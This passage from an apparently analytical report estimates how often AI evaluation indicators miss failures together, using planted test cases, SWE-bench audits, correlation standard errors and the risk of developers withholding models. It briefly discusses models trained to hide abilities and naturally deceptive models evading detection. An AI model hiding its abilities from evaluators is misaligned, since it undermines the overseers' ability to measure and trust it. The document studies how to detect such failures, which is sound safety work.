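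Published comparisons often show that detectors have different weaknesses. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI agents found 80% as many broken tasks as the engineers did, but only 44% as many tests that were too weak (own arithmetic). OpenAI reports that the two reviews agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. These figures compare one fallible review with another, so they aren't true detection rates. Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs come closer to a planted test because they had reference answers, but they tested only AI judges.

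Some of the example portfolio's indicators would be harder to test. Testers can run a modified model on a coding benchmark, but this does not change a company's figure for the share of code that AI wrote. They could instead insert sessions with a known amount of AI-written code into the company's logs and check whether the counting method measures it correctly. The hardest fault to plant is a developer withholding its best model, because outside testers cannot simulate this without the developer's help. In the earlier checklist, such withholding contributed more to the any-one rule's failure than faulty test items did.

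### The precision of 50 cases

The error correlation between two indicators has a standard error of roughly

(1 − ρ²) / √(N − 1)

where N is the number of independent cases. With 50 planted cases and a correlation of 0.39, this is 0.848 / 7, or about 0.12. Two standard errors on either side give a range from 0.15 to 0.63. If that range applied to every pair, the n_eff of six indicators would lie between 1.4 and 3.4, and six alarms would raise a 10% prior to somewhere between 35% and 83% (own arithmetic).

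This formula suits continuous, normally distributed errors, but misses are yes-or-no events. If each indicator misses 20% of the time, 50 models yield only about 10 misses per indicator. Suppose both indicators miss the same 5 models, and each misses 5 others alone. The correlation between their misses is 0.375. With 10 misses each, it would be 0.50 if they shared 6 and 0.25 if they shared 4. The standard error for such data is about 0.16, which widens the range for n_eff to between 1.3 and 4.4 (own arithmetic).

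If every pair of indicators has the same correlation and the errors are normal, using all 15 pairs together reduces the standard error of the common correlation to about 0.07 and puts n_eff between 1.7 and 2.6 (own arithmetic). But the example portfolio assumes different correlations within and between its groups, so an analyst would have to estimate at least two correlations from the same 50 cases.

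| Own arithmetic, correlation of 0.39 | Standard error | Range for n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, one pair, normal errors | 0.12 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| 50 cases, one pair, yes-or-no misses | 0.16 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| 50 cases, all pairs with one correlation | 0.07 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 290 cases, one pair, normal errors | 0.05 | 1.7 to 2.4 |

Fifty cases would reveal more about joint misses than about the exact correlation. If none were a joint miss, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss probability would be 5.8%. That result would also help to choose between models, because it has a 22% chance under the beta-binomial model fitted to the portfolio but only a 1% chance under the common-shock model (own arithmetic). An observer who had considered the two models equally likely would then strongly favour the beta-binomial, in which difficulty varies smoothly, at least for the planted cases.

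### Do these failures predict the ones that matter?

The main objection to all these data is that they may describe the wrong failures, because the errors people find depend on where they look. OpenAI audited problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. Tests that were too lenient would have produced passes, which the audit did not examine. The company began to question the benchmark after progress on it slowed. If the benchmark's faults had produced steady gains instead, the scores might have looked like real progress for much longer.

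Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found documented quality problems in 40. Those 40 were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20. The age difference may exist because benchmark makers have improved their methods or because people have had longer to examine the older tests. If scrutiny explains the difference, some of the 20 apparently clean benchmarks may have problems that no one has found yet.

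Looking for related faults can also exaggerate dependence, as with the pumps that staff checked only after finding another failure. Similarly, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro after finding problems in its predecessor. Reviewing randomly selected benchmarks on a fixed schedule would largely remove this bias, but it would take more work than following up suspicions. Until then, the errors found are better evidence that a shared fault can occur than of how often it does.

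Planted errors avoid this kind of selection but may be easier to detect than real ones. A model trained to hide an ability may show signs that a naturally deceptive model would not. Suppose indicators miss 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and miss independently within each group. If 10% of planted cases are hard but 50% of real ones are, each indicator misses 14% of the planted cases and 30% of the real ones. All six indicators in a set miss 0.16% of the planted cases and 0.78% of the real ones, so the joint miss rate rises by a factor of five while the individual rate only about doubles (own arithmetic).

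Testers can plant cases of varying difficulty and report the results for each level. A separate team could build the cases without knowing which indicators will be used to detect them. Observers could then calculate the joint miss probability for whatever share of hard cases they think is realistic. For real cases harder than any the testers know how to build, the planted results can only suggest a minimum risk.

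Small failures may also have different causes from large ones. A wrong answer key usually costs a benchmark a few points, and it is hard to imagine one silencing all six indicators. A developer could silence them all by hiding its best model, but an audit of test questions would not detect that. Nuclear analysts already treat complete failures separately from partial ones, and they also discard old data when conditions change. Ma and colleagues record that successive updates moved the starting year of the data from 1985 to 1991 and then to 1997.

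The best reply is to use small failures only for the causes they share with large ones. Planted cases can estimate how often test recognition, poor elicitation or faulty graders make several indicators miss together, but not how often developers withhold models, so the risk from secrecy needs its own assumption. Suppose 50 planted cases produce no joint miss, which limits the testable part of the risk to 5.8%, and the analyst gives secrecy the checklist's uncalibrated high score of 4%. The combined upper figure is 9.6%. With 1,000 clean cases it would fall to 4.3%, nearly all of it from the assumption about secrecy (own arithmetic). An outside inspection of the developer's unreleased models would then be more useful than another thousand planted cases.
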